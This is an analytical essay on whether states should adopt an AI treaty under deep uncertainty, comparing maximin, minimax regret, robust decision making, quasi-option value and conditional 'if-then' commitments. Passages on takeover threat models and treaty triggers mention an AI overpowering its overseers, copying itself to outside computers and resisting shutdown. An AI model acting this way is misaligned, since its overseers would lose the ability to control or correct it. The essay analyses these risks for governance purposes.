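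Sceptics who reject all estimates of extinction risk help Gardiner's case here. The computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, to whom Tokson was replying, argue that policymakers should not rely on such estimates because nobody can quantify the risk. If they are right, this condition holds. By the same reasoning, the better Tokson's method of multiplying probabilities works, the less reason there is to use maximin, which he recommends for AI.

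The condition about gains fails for development limits. It is fairly plausible when the gains are money, since in Jones's model even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But people care a lot about living longer, and in the same model longer lives justify a much larger risk. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them, and extinction is the best candidate for such an outcome. However, a long halt would also lead to deaths, so the gains from development are of the same kind as the loss from extinction. The condition holds for readiness obligations, because a state that reports incidents gives up staff time, money and some secrecy, while work on new medicines continues.

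Unrestricted development could plainly have an unacceptable outcome, so that condition is met. But Gardiner's approach also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which no AI treaty can do. If one state secretly builds superintelligence, people in every member state could die, so the worst outcome is extinction whether or not a government signs. Readiness obligations guarantee even less than a ban does. Insurance, Gardiner's everyday example, is easier to justify because the policyholder knows that it will pay out.

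A strict reading of the conditions supports neither readiness obligations nor development limits. A looser reading would require only that the cautious option make the unacceptable outcome less likely. That supports readiness obligations, but it supports development limits only for a government that thinks it would lose little by waiting.

Tokson leaves out the condition about gains. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevents outweigh the harms, but this brings back the weighing that maximin was supposed to avoid. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill he supported that would have imposed basic safety requirements on leading developers. A law like that gives up far less than a treaty that stops those developers.

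### Steel's tests and Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, accepts the Rio Declaration's rule that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious threats. To avoid paralysis, he also requires precautions to be proportionate, which means meeting two tests. The first is consistency, which means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. The second is efficiency, which means choosing the cheapest consistent precaution. In practice, a government picks a safety target, then sets the evidence requirement as low as it can without creating a contradiction.

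Suppose a government wants to avoid anything that could permanently end humanity's control over its future, and requires only a plausible way for the harm to happen. It would then have to avoid AI development. But it might have to avoid a strict halt too, because members who sabotaged a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war from which humanity never recovered, or drive the work into secret laboratories that take less care. Under this version of the principle, the government would have to both support and oppose the halt.

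The government could instead act only on harms that the median expert considers at least 1% likely, but the principle would then depend on the probabilities it was meant to do without. AI catastrophe would meet this threshold, according to Grace's survey. Nobody has run a comparable survey on the dangers of enforcing a halt, so it remains disputed whether strict limits are consistent with the principle. A cap that Washington and Beijing accepted, with no plan to attack outsiders, would be more likely to satisfy it. A reporting duty satisfies it fairly easily, since the main danger is that reports leak hazardous methods, and the parties can restrict what they share.

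Efficiency favours readiness obligations only if they meet the target. Reports and tests don't stop a dangerous training run, so a government that wants to keep the risk below a certain level may find that a cap is the cheapest measure that works. Steel also rules out endless delay. A government that answered every new warning with another reporting duty would be using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone action, which the Rio Declaration forbids.

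Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against possible catastrophes. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians put off measures that cost money now and pay off much later. Both are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result. His third reason applies where nobody can assign probabilities, so its application to AI is disputed in the same way as Gardiner's condition.

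*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes a separate rule for irreversible harms whose size or likelihood regulators don't know. Under this rule, regulators should pay for the option of preventing the harm later. The rule fits readiness obligations well, since tools for checking compliance would make a later limit possible. It gives less support to an immediate ban.

### Whether to judge one model or all of them

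A government applying any of these versions must first decide what to assess, such as a single AI model or a whole series of them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the principle may not require or even permit a ban on powerful AI, because the answer depends on the scope of the decision. Training one slightly better model adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, so a government considering it alone will probably allow it. The same government might forbid the whole series if it considered the models together. If each of a hundred models had an independent 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%.

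The principle does not determine which scope is right. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow scope, as they have on climate change. The problem is worse for a regulator who licenses models one at a time than for states negotiating a treaty, because a treaty applies for years to all training above some limit. But a wide scope also includes more of the benefits, and a series of models that carries a 5% risk may also produce most of the new medicines.

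Vredenburgh was replying to an article by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for what might prevent it. They think a ban is more likely to follow an accident than careful reflection. Vredenburgh doubts that accidents will give enough warning of every danger. Some risks build up as societies come to depend on many connected AI systems, much as banks became fragile before the 2008 financial crisis. She recommends monitoring and stress tests for these risks. Her definition of an existential threat includes a collapse in human well-being, so it is broader than AI catastrophe as defined here. She also argues that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules loose, hoping that a disaster would win support for a ban, would be using the victims merely as a means.

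### Do states already have a precautionary duty?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published in the Michigan Journal of International Law, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to guard against AI catastrophe. If they are right, a treaty would only need to spell out how. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law and has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They think the alarm among AI experts meets the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They also tie precaution to the human right to life, under which states must protect people from private companies as well as from officials.

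Rio is a declaration, so it does not bind states by itself. The principle would bind states that never agreed to it in a treaty only if it had become customary law, meaning that states generally follow it and accept it as law. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 opinion in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward this. In 2024 the full tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach when greenhouse gases threaten the sea.

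Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities against this view. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised the principle as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks it obliges states to act, but only to protect the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also use precaution. Those treaties show that states can extend the principle by agreement, but they are weaker evidence that a general rule already covers AI.

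The United States would be especially hard to hold to such a rule. A state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it. In 2002 John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House, said that the US government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle "mythical", like a unicorn. One speech doesn't establish persistent objection, but it suggests how the United States might respond.

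Even if the principle is binding custom, courts have mostly drawn modest duties from it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in 2009 for failing to assess an industrial danger properly and inform the public. In 2001 Ireland asked the Law of the Sea tribunal to order Britain to stop a nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal instead told both countries to exchange information about the plant's risks. These duties look like readiness obligations. The closest precedent for a cap is the tribunal's provisional order of 1999 on southern bluefin tuna, which held Australia, Japan and New Zealand to catch limits they had already agreed. An order to stop the AI industry would go much further, because nobody has agreed limits for it.

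Druzin and colleagues argue that states can't use the cost of AI regulation as a defence for inaction, because the Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective" means reaching a goal as cheaply as possible and doesn't require the benefits to exceed the costs. This is a fair reading, but it leaves open how ambitious the goal must be. A state could choose the modest goal of detecting danger early, meet it cheaply and claim to have complied. The law also doesn't clearly require developers to prove that their systems are safe. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues accept that a reading of the principle strong enough to reverse it still lacks enough international support.

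The right to life doesn't fill the gap left by the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues argue that no legitimate aim could make human extinction proportionate. That is surely true, but a government deciding about AI is choosing whether to accept a disputed chance of extinction. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has also encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example by limiting disease outbreaks, so a long halt to AI development would need a justification under the same right. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has courts that could hear a case, but neither the United States nor China has accepted the jurisdiction of a human rights court.

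The law is more useful to a government that wants to act than to someone trying to force it to act. In a dispute over beef hormones, the WTO's appeal body held that governments may rely in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". In a later case on asbestos, it added that they need not follow the scientific majority. If a minority of experts think an AI catastrophe is highly probable, their view could therefore help AI treaty members defend a ban on selling chips to non-members. The members would still need a proper risk assessment, because the European Union lost the hormones case for failing to base its import ban on one.

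## Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

Maximin, the rule behind Gardiner's conditions, is one of several rules for choosing a policy without first agreeing on a probability. These rules are meant for deep uncertainty, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model links actions to consequences. AI catastrophe fits both parts of the definition, since experts' probabilities differ enormously and there is no accepted model of how training, testing and government action would combine to cause or prevent it.

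### Four rules and one table of losses

Suppose a government considers two cases. Without a treaty, people would probably lose control of AI in the high-risk case and almost certainly keep it in the low-risk case. The losses in the table are invented, on a scale where having no treaty in the high-risk case is a loss of 100.

| Policy | Loss if the risk is low | Loss if the risk is high | Largest regret |
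|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Readiness obligations | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Prohibition | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Readiness obligations cut the high-risk loss to 40 because governments with good tests and incident reports might notice the danger in time to stop it. Prohibition leads to a loss of 30 in the low-risk case, mostly from missed medical advances and economic growth. The loss is smaller in the high-risk case because the AI it prevents would have brought fewer benefits, although a secret project could still cause disaster.

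Maximin compares the worst loss from each policy. These are 100, 40 and 30, so it selects prohibition.

Minimax regret selects the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss from the policy that would have been best given the actual level of risk. If the risk turns out to be high, prohibition would have been best, so having no treaty brings a regret of 80 and readiness a regret of 20. If the risk turns out to be low, prohibition brings a regret of 30. Readiness has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects it.

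The Hurwicz rule, which *Plausible Priors* lists among the alternatives to expected value, takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst results. It favors readiness if the worst result gets a weight between about 3% and 64%, and prohibition if the weight is higher. The weight expresses how pessimistic the government wants to be, so no evidence about AI can show that it is wrong.

If the government could assign a probability q to the high-risk case, the expected losses would be 100q with no treaty, 2 + 38q with readiness and 30 − 10q with prohibition. Readiness has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 3% and 58%, which are the break-even points for the two steps up in strictness, calculated as before. Two ministers who put the high-risk case at 5% and 50% can therefore support the same treaty without settling their disagreement.

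In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out a rule, called maxmin expected utility, for someone who accepts a range of probabilities. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, then chooses the option with the highest result. With a range of 0.1% to 50%, the worst expected losses are 50 for no treaty, 21 for readiness and about 30 for prohibition, so the government chooses readiness. The choice changes to prohibition when the top of the range passes about 74%. The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range narrows to one number, and maximin, which selects prohibition, if the range runs from 0% to 100%.

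### How much depends on the entries

Readiness does well here largely because it removes 60% of the loss in the high-risk case. The next table changes one entry at a time.

| Change | Maximin selects | Minimax regret selects | Readiness has the lowest expected loss if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prohibition | Readiness | 3–58% |
| Readiness leaves a high-risk loss of 60, not 40 | Prohibition | Prohibition | 5–41% |
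| Readiness leaves a high-risk loss of 90 | Prohibition | Prohibition | 17–29% |
| Prohibition costs 45, not 30, if the risk is low | Readiness | Readiness | 3–68% |
| Prohibition leaves a high-risk loss of 60, not 20 | Readiness | Readiness | Above 3% |

Readiness is no longer the minimax-regret choice if its loss in the high-risk case exceeds 50. If that loss exceeds about 95, readiness doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any probability.

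Reports and tests reduce the loss only if somebody acts on them, and the record so far is discouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the American research organisation RAND, notes that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Even the Hugging Face hack in 2026 had not led to binding limits by early December. A government that expects its successors to ignore warnings should enter a figure closer to 90 than to 40.

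Advocates of prohibition also rely on optimistic entries. If a ban drove the work into secret laboratories, leaving a loss of 60 in the high-risk case, readiness would be the better policy in both cases, so no decision rule would favour prohibition.

### The objection that worst-case rules ignore likelihood

Maximin would select prohibition even if everyone agreed that the high-risk case had a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Its defenders can answer that this wouldn't be deep uncertainty, since everyone would agree on a probability. But even widely varying estimates contain some information. Hardly any expert thinks catastrophe is certain, yet maximin judges the no-treaty policy as though the high-risk case were certain.

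The RAND report raises a related problem with the common argument that under-preparing for advanced AI is worse than over-preparing. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, since a little more might always prevent some catastrophe. Planning for a bad case is easier to defend than choosing a policy as if that case were certain. Despite its title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) mainly argues that national-security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

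Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose a minister proposes a worldwide ban enforced by military strikes, with a loss of 60 if the risk is low and 5 if it is high. Its largest regret is 60, so the government rejects it. But the best achievable loss in the high-risk case is now 5 instead of 20, which raises readiness's largest regret to 35. The ordinary prohibition's largest regret is still 30, so the rule switches from readiness to prohibition. A negotiator who understood this could influence the outcome by proposing extreme options.

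### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Maxmin expected utility is less extreme than maximin, but somebody has to choose the range of probabilities. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that this choice mixes evidence with attitudes to uncertainty. If a ministry uses a range of 0.1% to 80%, for example, outsiders can't tell from the range alone whether it has very weak evidence or better evidence and a cautious minister.

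Hill, a decision theorist who has developed his approach partly with the philosopher Richard Bradley, separates the two. Experts provide several probability ranges, each inside the next, with more confidence in the wider ones. Policymakers then decide how much confidence the decision requires, with higher stakes requiring more. In one of Hill's examples, a doctor thinks each of two patients has a two-in-three chance of a disease, but one patient's tests all agree and the other's conflict. By ordinary expected value, both should get the same invasive treatment, but the doctor might reasonably be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict.

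Climate scientists already report their confidence separately from their probabilities. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites their estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The scientists have high confidence that this warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. None of the AI surveys described earlier provides estimates in this form, so the ranges below are invented. They apply to the original table of losses.

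| Confidence required | Range for q | Worst-case version selects | Policies that are better at every q in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4–10% | Readiness | Readiness beats both others |
| Medium | 1–40% | Readiness | Readiness beats prohibition |
| High | 0.1–80% | Prohibition | None |

The third column applies maxmin expected utility to each range. Higher stakes call for wider ranges, which include worse possibilities, so the government becomes more cautious as the stakes rise and chooses prohibition at the highest level. This partly answers the complaint that worst-case rules are always too cautious, because a government can use a narrow range, or even a single probability, when little is at stake.

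The last column uses a stricter test, unanimity, under which one policy beats another only if it has the lower expected loss at every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it passes this test and subjectively rational if it is better only by its worst expected result. Prohibition passes the unanimity test against readiness only if every probability in the range is above 58%. Raising the stakes means requiring more confidence, which widens the range and makes this condition harder to meet. The same requirement therefore supports caution under the worst-case rule, but under unanimity it means that costly limits need stronger evidence.

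Where no policy passes the unanimity test, the government needs a default. If the default is the status quo, most governments in 2026 would have no treaty, but a government already bound by a prohibition would keep it. Sceptics who object that the evidence for a ban isn't unanimous should accept that the same is true of the evidence against it.

It is also unclear what should count as high stakes. A reporting duty is a low-stakes commitment if we count only the loss of 2 that it imposes, but a government that relies on reporting alone risks a loss of 40, more than the largest loss from prohibition. The duty's small direct loss therefore doesn't justify choosing readiness over prohibition on weak evidence, though it helps justify choosing readiness over no treaty, since refusing the duty saves at most 2 and could add 60 to the loss.

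### Robust decision making, step by step

All these rules assume the losses are known. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, treats them as uncertain too. The participants first agree on their goals and list the available policies and the main uncertainties. Analysts then use computer models to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that make it fail. The participants revise the policies to deal with those conditions, weigh the drawbacks of the revisions, and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

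In 2007 Lempert and colleagues at RAND tested a southern California water agency's long-term plan, which had not allowed for climate change. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, and it failed in about 120 of 200 modelled futures. The failures came mainly from three things happening together: at least 10% less rain and snow, less of it soaking into the ground, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

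The agency could prepare for that combination without knowing how likely it was. If managers compared supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, the failures fell to about 30. Adding early investment in recycling and water storage reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. It won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

A toy version for the AI treaty has eight futures, in which the risk is high or low, governments act on warnings or ignore them, and a prohibition holds or drives the work into secret laboratories. When the risk is high, the loss under readiness is 40 if governments act and 90 if they don't, while the loss under prohibition is 20 if it holds and 60 if it doesn't. The low-risk losses are the same as before. If any loss above 50 counts as failure, having no treaty fails in four of the eight futures, and readiness and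 prohibition fail in two each.

Readiness fails when governments ignore warnings, which a conditional commitment to limit development could fix. Prohibition needs better verification because it fails when states or companies can hide their work.

The definition of failure is a value judgement, and it can determine the result. If any loss above 25 counts as failure, prohibition fails in six futures, including all the low-risk ones, and each of the other policies fails in four. Someone who cares most about avoiding extinction will want a higher threshold than someone worried about delayed medicine.

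The method can also show that people are arguing about the wrong uncertainty. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, two official bodies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without the programme, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND found that under almost any other assumption about compensation, renewal would save taxpayers money. An argument over an AI treaty might similarly depend on how future governments would respond to a warning, even though the public debate is mostly about the probability of catastrophe.

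### A trial on AI emergencies

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the principles of robust decision making to AI, although they study what governments should be able to do at home and don't compare treaties. Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether AI has begun to improve itself, and looked for scenarios to fit every combination. They then rated each government capability on how much it would help in each scenario, whether it had a substitute and what harm it might do.

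Most of the decision rules tested gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action close to the top. This suggests that a government could start on those two without settling how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but seldom decisive, so under that rule mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

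The ranking is tentative because the team assigned the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. RAND's forecasting report uses a less formal method and recommends similar measures, including technical expertise, testing, monitoring and forums for international coordination, whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and scale up their response as conditions change.

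The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, none of which had a realistic substitute, so a gap in any one could make the whole response fail. This is less encouraging for readiness obligations. If it holds up, a treaty that provides for incident reports and shared tests but gives nobody the power to shut down a data centre could fail to prevent most of the high-risk loss.

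### Who chooses the scenarios

An analysis that leaves out probabilities can still give some futures more weight than others. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. They cite 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning. Twelve involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities based on them also leaned heavily towards terrorism. In the toy example, half the futures are high-risk only because the analyst gave the risk two settings.

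Worst-case rules are even more sensitive, since adding a single scenario can reverse their recommendation. Suppose the original table had a third case, in which enforcing the prohibition starts a nuclear war, with losses of 150 under prohibition, 2 under readiness and 0 under no treaty. Maximin would then select readiness instead of prohibition, however unlikely the war is. Each side can describe a terrible outcome that the other's policy might cause, so maximin can't settle the treaty debate until both sides agree which outcomes are realistic.

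Limiting the list to dangers that have already occurred would be no more neutral. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that risk estimates are biased when analysts rely on past events and neglect speculative scenarios. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance and risk analysts estimate how likely and costly each would be, with the two groups refining each other's work. This would make it harder to fill the list with vague fears, but it requires the probabilities that robust methods try to avoid.

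A more modest safeguard is to let each side add scenarios and then publish which ones change the recommendation. Sceptics could then see whether a recommendation depends on a scenario they find absurd. If readiness still did well without that scenario, they could support readiness while continuing to reject the scenario. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly that experts, officials and the public should work through such analyses together.

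### A decision method for the superintelligence treaty

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers whether heads of government should sign the treaty banning superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper's method comes from safety engineering, where developers set out the claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe. The method tests whether decision-makers understand that case well enough to be accountable for the result, rather than comparing losses.

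Barrett and colleagues divide the book's argument into four claims, all of which must be true:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival.
- It could overpower the people overseeing it.
- The first lethal failure would be final.

The case for signing also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these claims far less fully, which is a serious gap.

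They also identify what the question leaves out, including catastrophes caused by weaker AI, steps that one country could take alone, and training methods that might produce safer systems. A government that considered only the three policies in the loss table would overlook the last two.

The analysis of reversibility is less convincing. It notes that a state could sign a treaty and later withdraw, or decline and sign later. But a state can sign later only if catastrophe hasn't happened first, and withdrawing wouldn't bring back people who died waiting for new medicines.

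Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in the hardest of four categories, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. Nobody can check arguments about such systems against experience, so other experts can only judge the reasoning. For these cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding through iterative development or gradual deployment. This advice is hard to apply to the treaty, because its supporters believe that continuing to develop AI could kill everyone.

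The paper doesn't reach a conclusion on signing, and the team ran out of time to draft the personal statement of understanding that a head of government would complete. In their trial on a fictional robotics company, the statement lists each thing the decision-maker doesn't fully understand and whether the decision depends on it. A leader choosing between readiness and prohibition would have to list whether governments would act on a warning.

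## Committing now or waiting for evidence

A leader who can't choose between readiness and prohibition may want to wait until scientists know more. The government can leave the treaty unsigned while companies keep building, or it can stop them from building while researchers investigate. Either could lead to an irreversible loss.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop a wilderness whose future value is unknown. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. People who leave a forest standing can still clear it later, but they can't undo the clearing. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest with preserving it forever. It leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now and deciding once its value is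 clearer. The expected gain from adding that option is called quasi-option value.

Suppose a far more capable AI would bring a gain of 100 if people can control it and a loss of 1,000 if they can't. A government puts the chance of losing control at 5%. Building the AI now has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45. Never building it is worth zero, so if those are the only two options, the government should build it.

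But suppose a halt of a few years would reduce the gain by only a tenth, and researchers would learn during the halt whether people could control the system. The government would then build it only if they could, for an expected value of 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. The quasi-option value is 40.5.

With these invented figures, a permanent ban is better than building now only if the chance of losing control is above 9%. A temporary halt that settles the question is better than building now if the chance is above 1%. The prospect of learning therefore gives people with fairly low estimates a reason to support a halt, though not the adviser whose estimate is 0.1%.

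The halt is worthwhile only if researchers learn something, because otherwise it only delays the gain. If they would detect only some of the uncontrollable systems, and the government would build in every other case, they would have to detect at least 19% of those systems for the halt to be worthwhile.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI if, as Bostrom expects, safety research progresses fastest once the finished system exists. A strict halt could then prevent the government from getting some of the evidence it is waiting for.

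### When expecting to learn justifies less caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed that expecting better evidence is not always a reason for a government to be more careful in the meantime. In the paper's model, people consume a product in two periods, and consumption in both periods adds to a harm of unknown size, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, only one of which will learn more about the harm before the second period.

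A society that will learn more can adjust its later consumption to the evidence. It expects to be better off, so it has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its later exposure will depend on what it learns, which makes its future more variable and gives it a reason to consume less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble) and their prudence (how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier). The prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion, and even then only for certain kinds of preferences or risks.

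For one common family of preferences, the condition is that relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, is below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people could not undo the harm. With a value of 2, it increased consumption when the harm was reversible and had mixed effects when it wasn't.

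Jones finds that even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction, but within this family that result requires a value above 1. Anyone who relies on it therefore can't assume that the prospect of learning is a reason for more caution.

The model suits harms that build up gradually and that people can offset by cutting back later, such as growing dependence on connected AI systems. It doesn't suit a single training run that produces an uncontrollable AI, because cutting back afterwards wouldn't help. The forest is a better comparison for that case. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis". Expecting to know more in five years is therefore not enough to justify either a treaty or a delay in signing one.

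### Two losses that may be permanent

The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where acting early may waste money irrecoverably and delay may allow irreversible warming. With AI, the irreversible loss from delay would be the catastrophe itself.

A treaty's permanent losses would include deaths caused by delays in new medicines. An agency with the power to inspect every large data centre might also remain after the danger that justified it has passed, because its staff and the governments that find it useful would have reasons to keep it.

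Suppose that, in the earlier example, the halt might become permanent even after researchers had shown that people could control the system. If the chance of losing control is 5%, halting is better than building now as long as the chance of a permanent halt is below about 47%. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2%, the chance of a permanent halt must be below about 12%. People who think the danger is low therefore have good reason to care a great deal about how a treaty ends.

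### Whether the evidence would come in time

A government that waits to sign needs a warning early enough to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and set up inspections. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and expanded its mandate under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968. If Christiano is right that an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, states would not have time to do anything similar.

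Progress could also jump. A nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory argued in TIME in late 2024 that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design that made today's language models possible, might allow developers to train human-level AI in a few months. It concluded that the rules must be in place before then. The article also quotes LeCun's view that the debate is like "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". His comparison is reassuring if the dangerous systems are decades away, or if people can learn from the first serious accident, as engineers could study a crashed jet and improve the next one.

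Evidence might also arrive in time but fail to persuade people. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected even their best near-term indicators to resolve little of their disagreement, so a government that waits for the two camps to agree could still be waiting after several serious warnings.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) accept that the public may respond only to actual harm. They therefore want companies to report AI incidents now, so that governments and the public at least hear about the early ones.

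### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A conditional commitment lets states do the slow legal work now and postpone the burdensome duty until an agreed trigger is met. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others recommended in 2024. Under the treaty, the United States, China and any other members would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control.

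AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come. Work on narrow systems, such as those for finding medicines, could continue. Developers could also train more general models if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the TIME article describes as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

Scholefield and colleagues, two of them from the same nonprofit, set out a fuller version. A threshold for training computation would identify the models that need scrutiny. The institutes would then test those models during development, with access to their internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused.

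The proposal is unclear about what happens to models that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous. Developers should convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, but they must pause only if an institute decides that it is unacceptable. Many models could fall in between because current tests can't certify that a system is safe, as the UK's institute acknowledges. If the pause covers these models, the treaty comes close to banning everything above the limit; otherwise, it is mostly a duty to allow testing. States would need to settle this before signing.

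A trigger stated as a probability also reopens the dispute over how likely catastrophe is. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median of 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.0016% a year, just under the proposed limit. The concerned group's 20% is about 0.3% a year, well over 100 times the limit. These estimates cover all AI rather than one model, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of certifier could determine whether the duty takes effect.

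An observable trigger would leave less to argue about. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from a result that would convince policymakers and then design a test for it. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. An equivalent for loss of control might be an AI that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running despite its developer's attempts to shut it down.

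### Late, gamed and false triggers

An observable trigger could still come too late if the first system to meet it was already beyond control. Limits on computation apply before anyone has seen what a model can do, but they become outdated as algorithms improve. The limits proposed for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit that officials review annually could let through models equivalent to ones trained with three times the computation it allows. Reviews every two months would reduce that to about 1.2 times.

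Developers have a financial interest in passing the tests, and small changes to a test's prompts can greatly alter the result. The institutes are independent of the developers but not of their own governments. Security rules may allow each institute to closely examine only the models built in its own country, so the American and Chinese institutes would have to accept each other's results. A government that feared losing its lead could pressure its institute not to report a dangerous result.

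False alarms could also be common. Suppose 5% of the models that reach a test are uncontrollable, and the test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the controllable ones. About 70% of its alarms would be false. Governments would still be right to act on each alarm, because a flagged model would have about a 30% chance of being uncontrollable, above the 9% at which even a permanent ban was worthwhile in the earlier example. But after several false alarms, ministers might find it hard to justify another halt.

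### Why a sceptic might sign, and whether it counts

Suppose a limit on AI development would cost a country 100. If the limit takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs, a sceptical government that puts the chance of the trigger at 1% expects a cost of 1, compared with 100 for an immediate limit. A worried government that puts the chance at 50% expects a cost of 50 but thinks the protection is worth more. Both governments can therefore sign the same treaty without first agreeing on the risk.

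If one government signs an AI treaty because it expects the trigger to be met and the other signs because it doesn't, they can't both be right. One objection is that their agreement is therefore not evidence that the treaty is a good one. Mongin illustrates this problem, which he calls spurious unanimity, with a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a way of life they consider backward, while others expect it to add a little convenience without threatening traditions they value. He argues that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to fund the bridge.

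But Mongin doesn't think spurious agreement counts against a proposal. He also separates whether shared preferences show that a choice is good from whether a collective decision is legitimate. Two governments can bind themselves by consent even if their reasons conflict.

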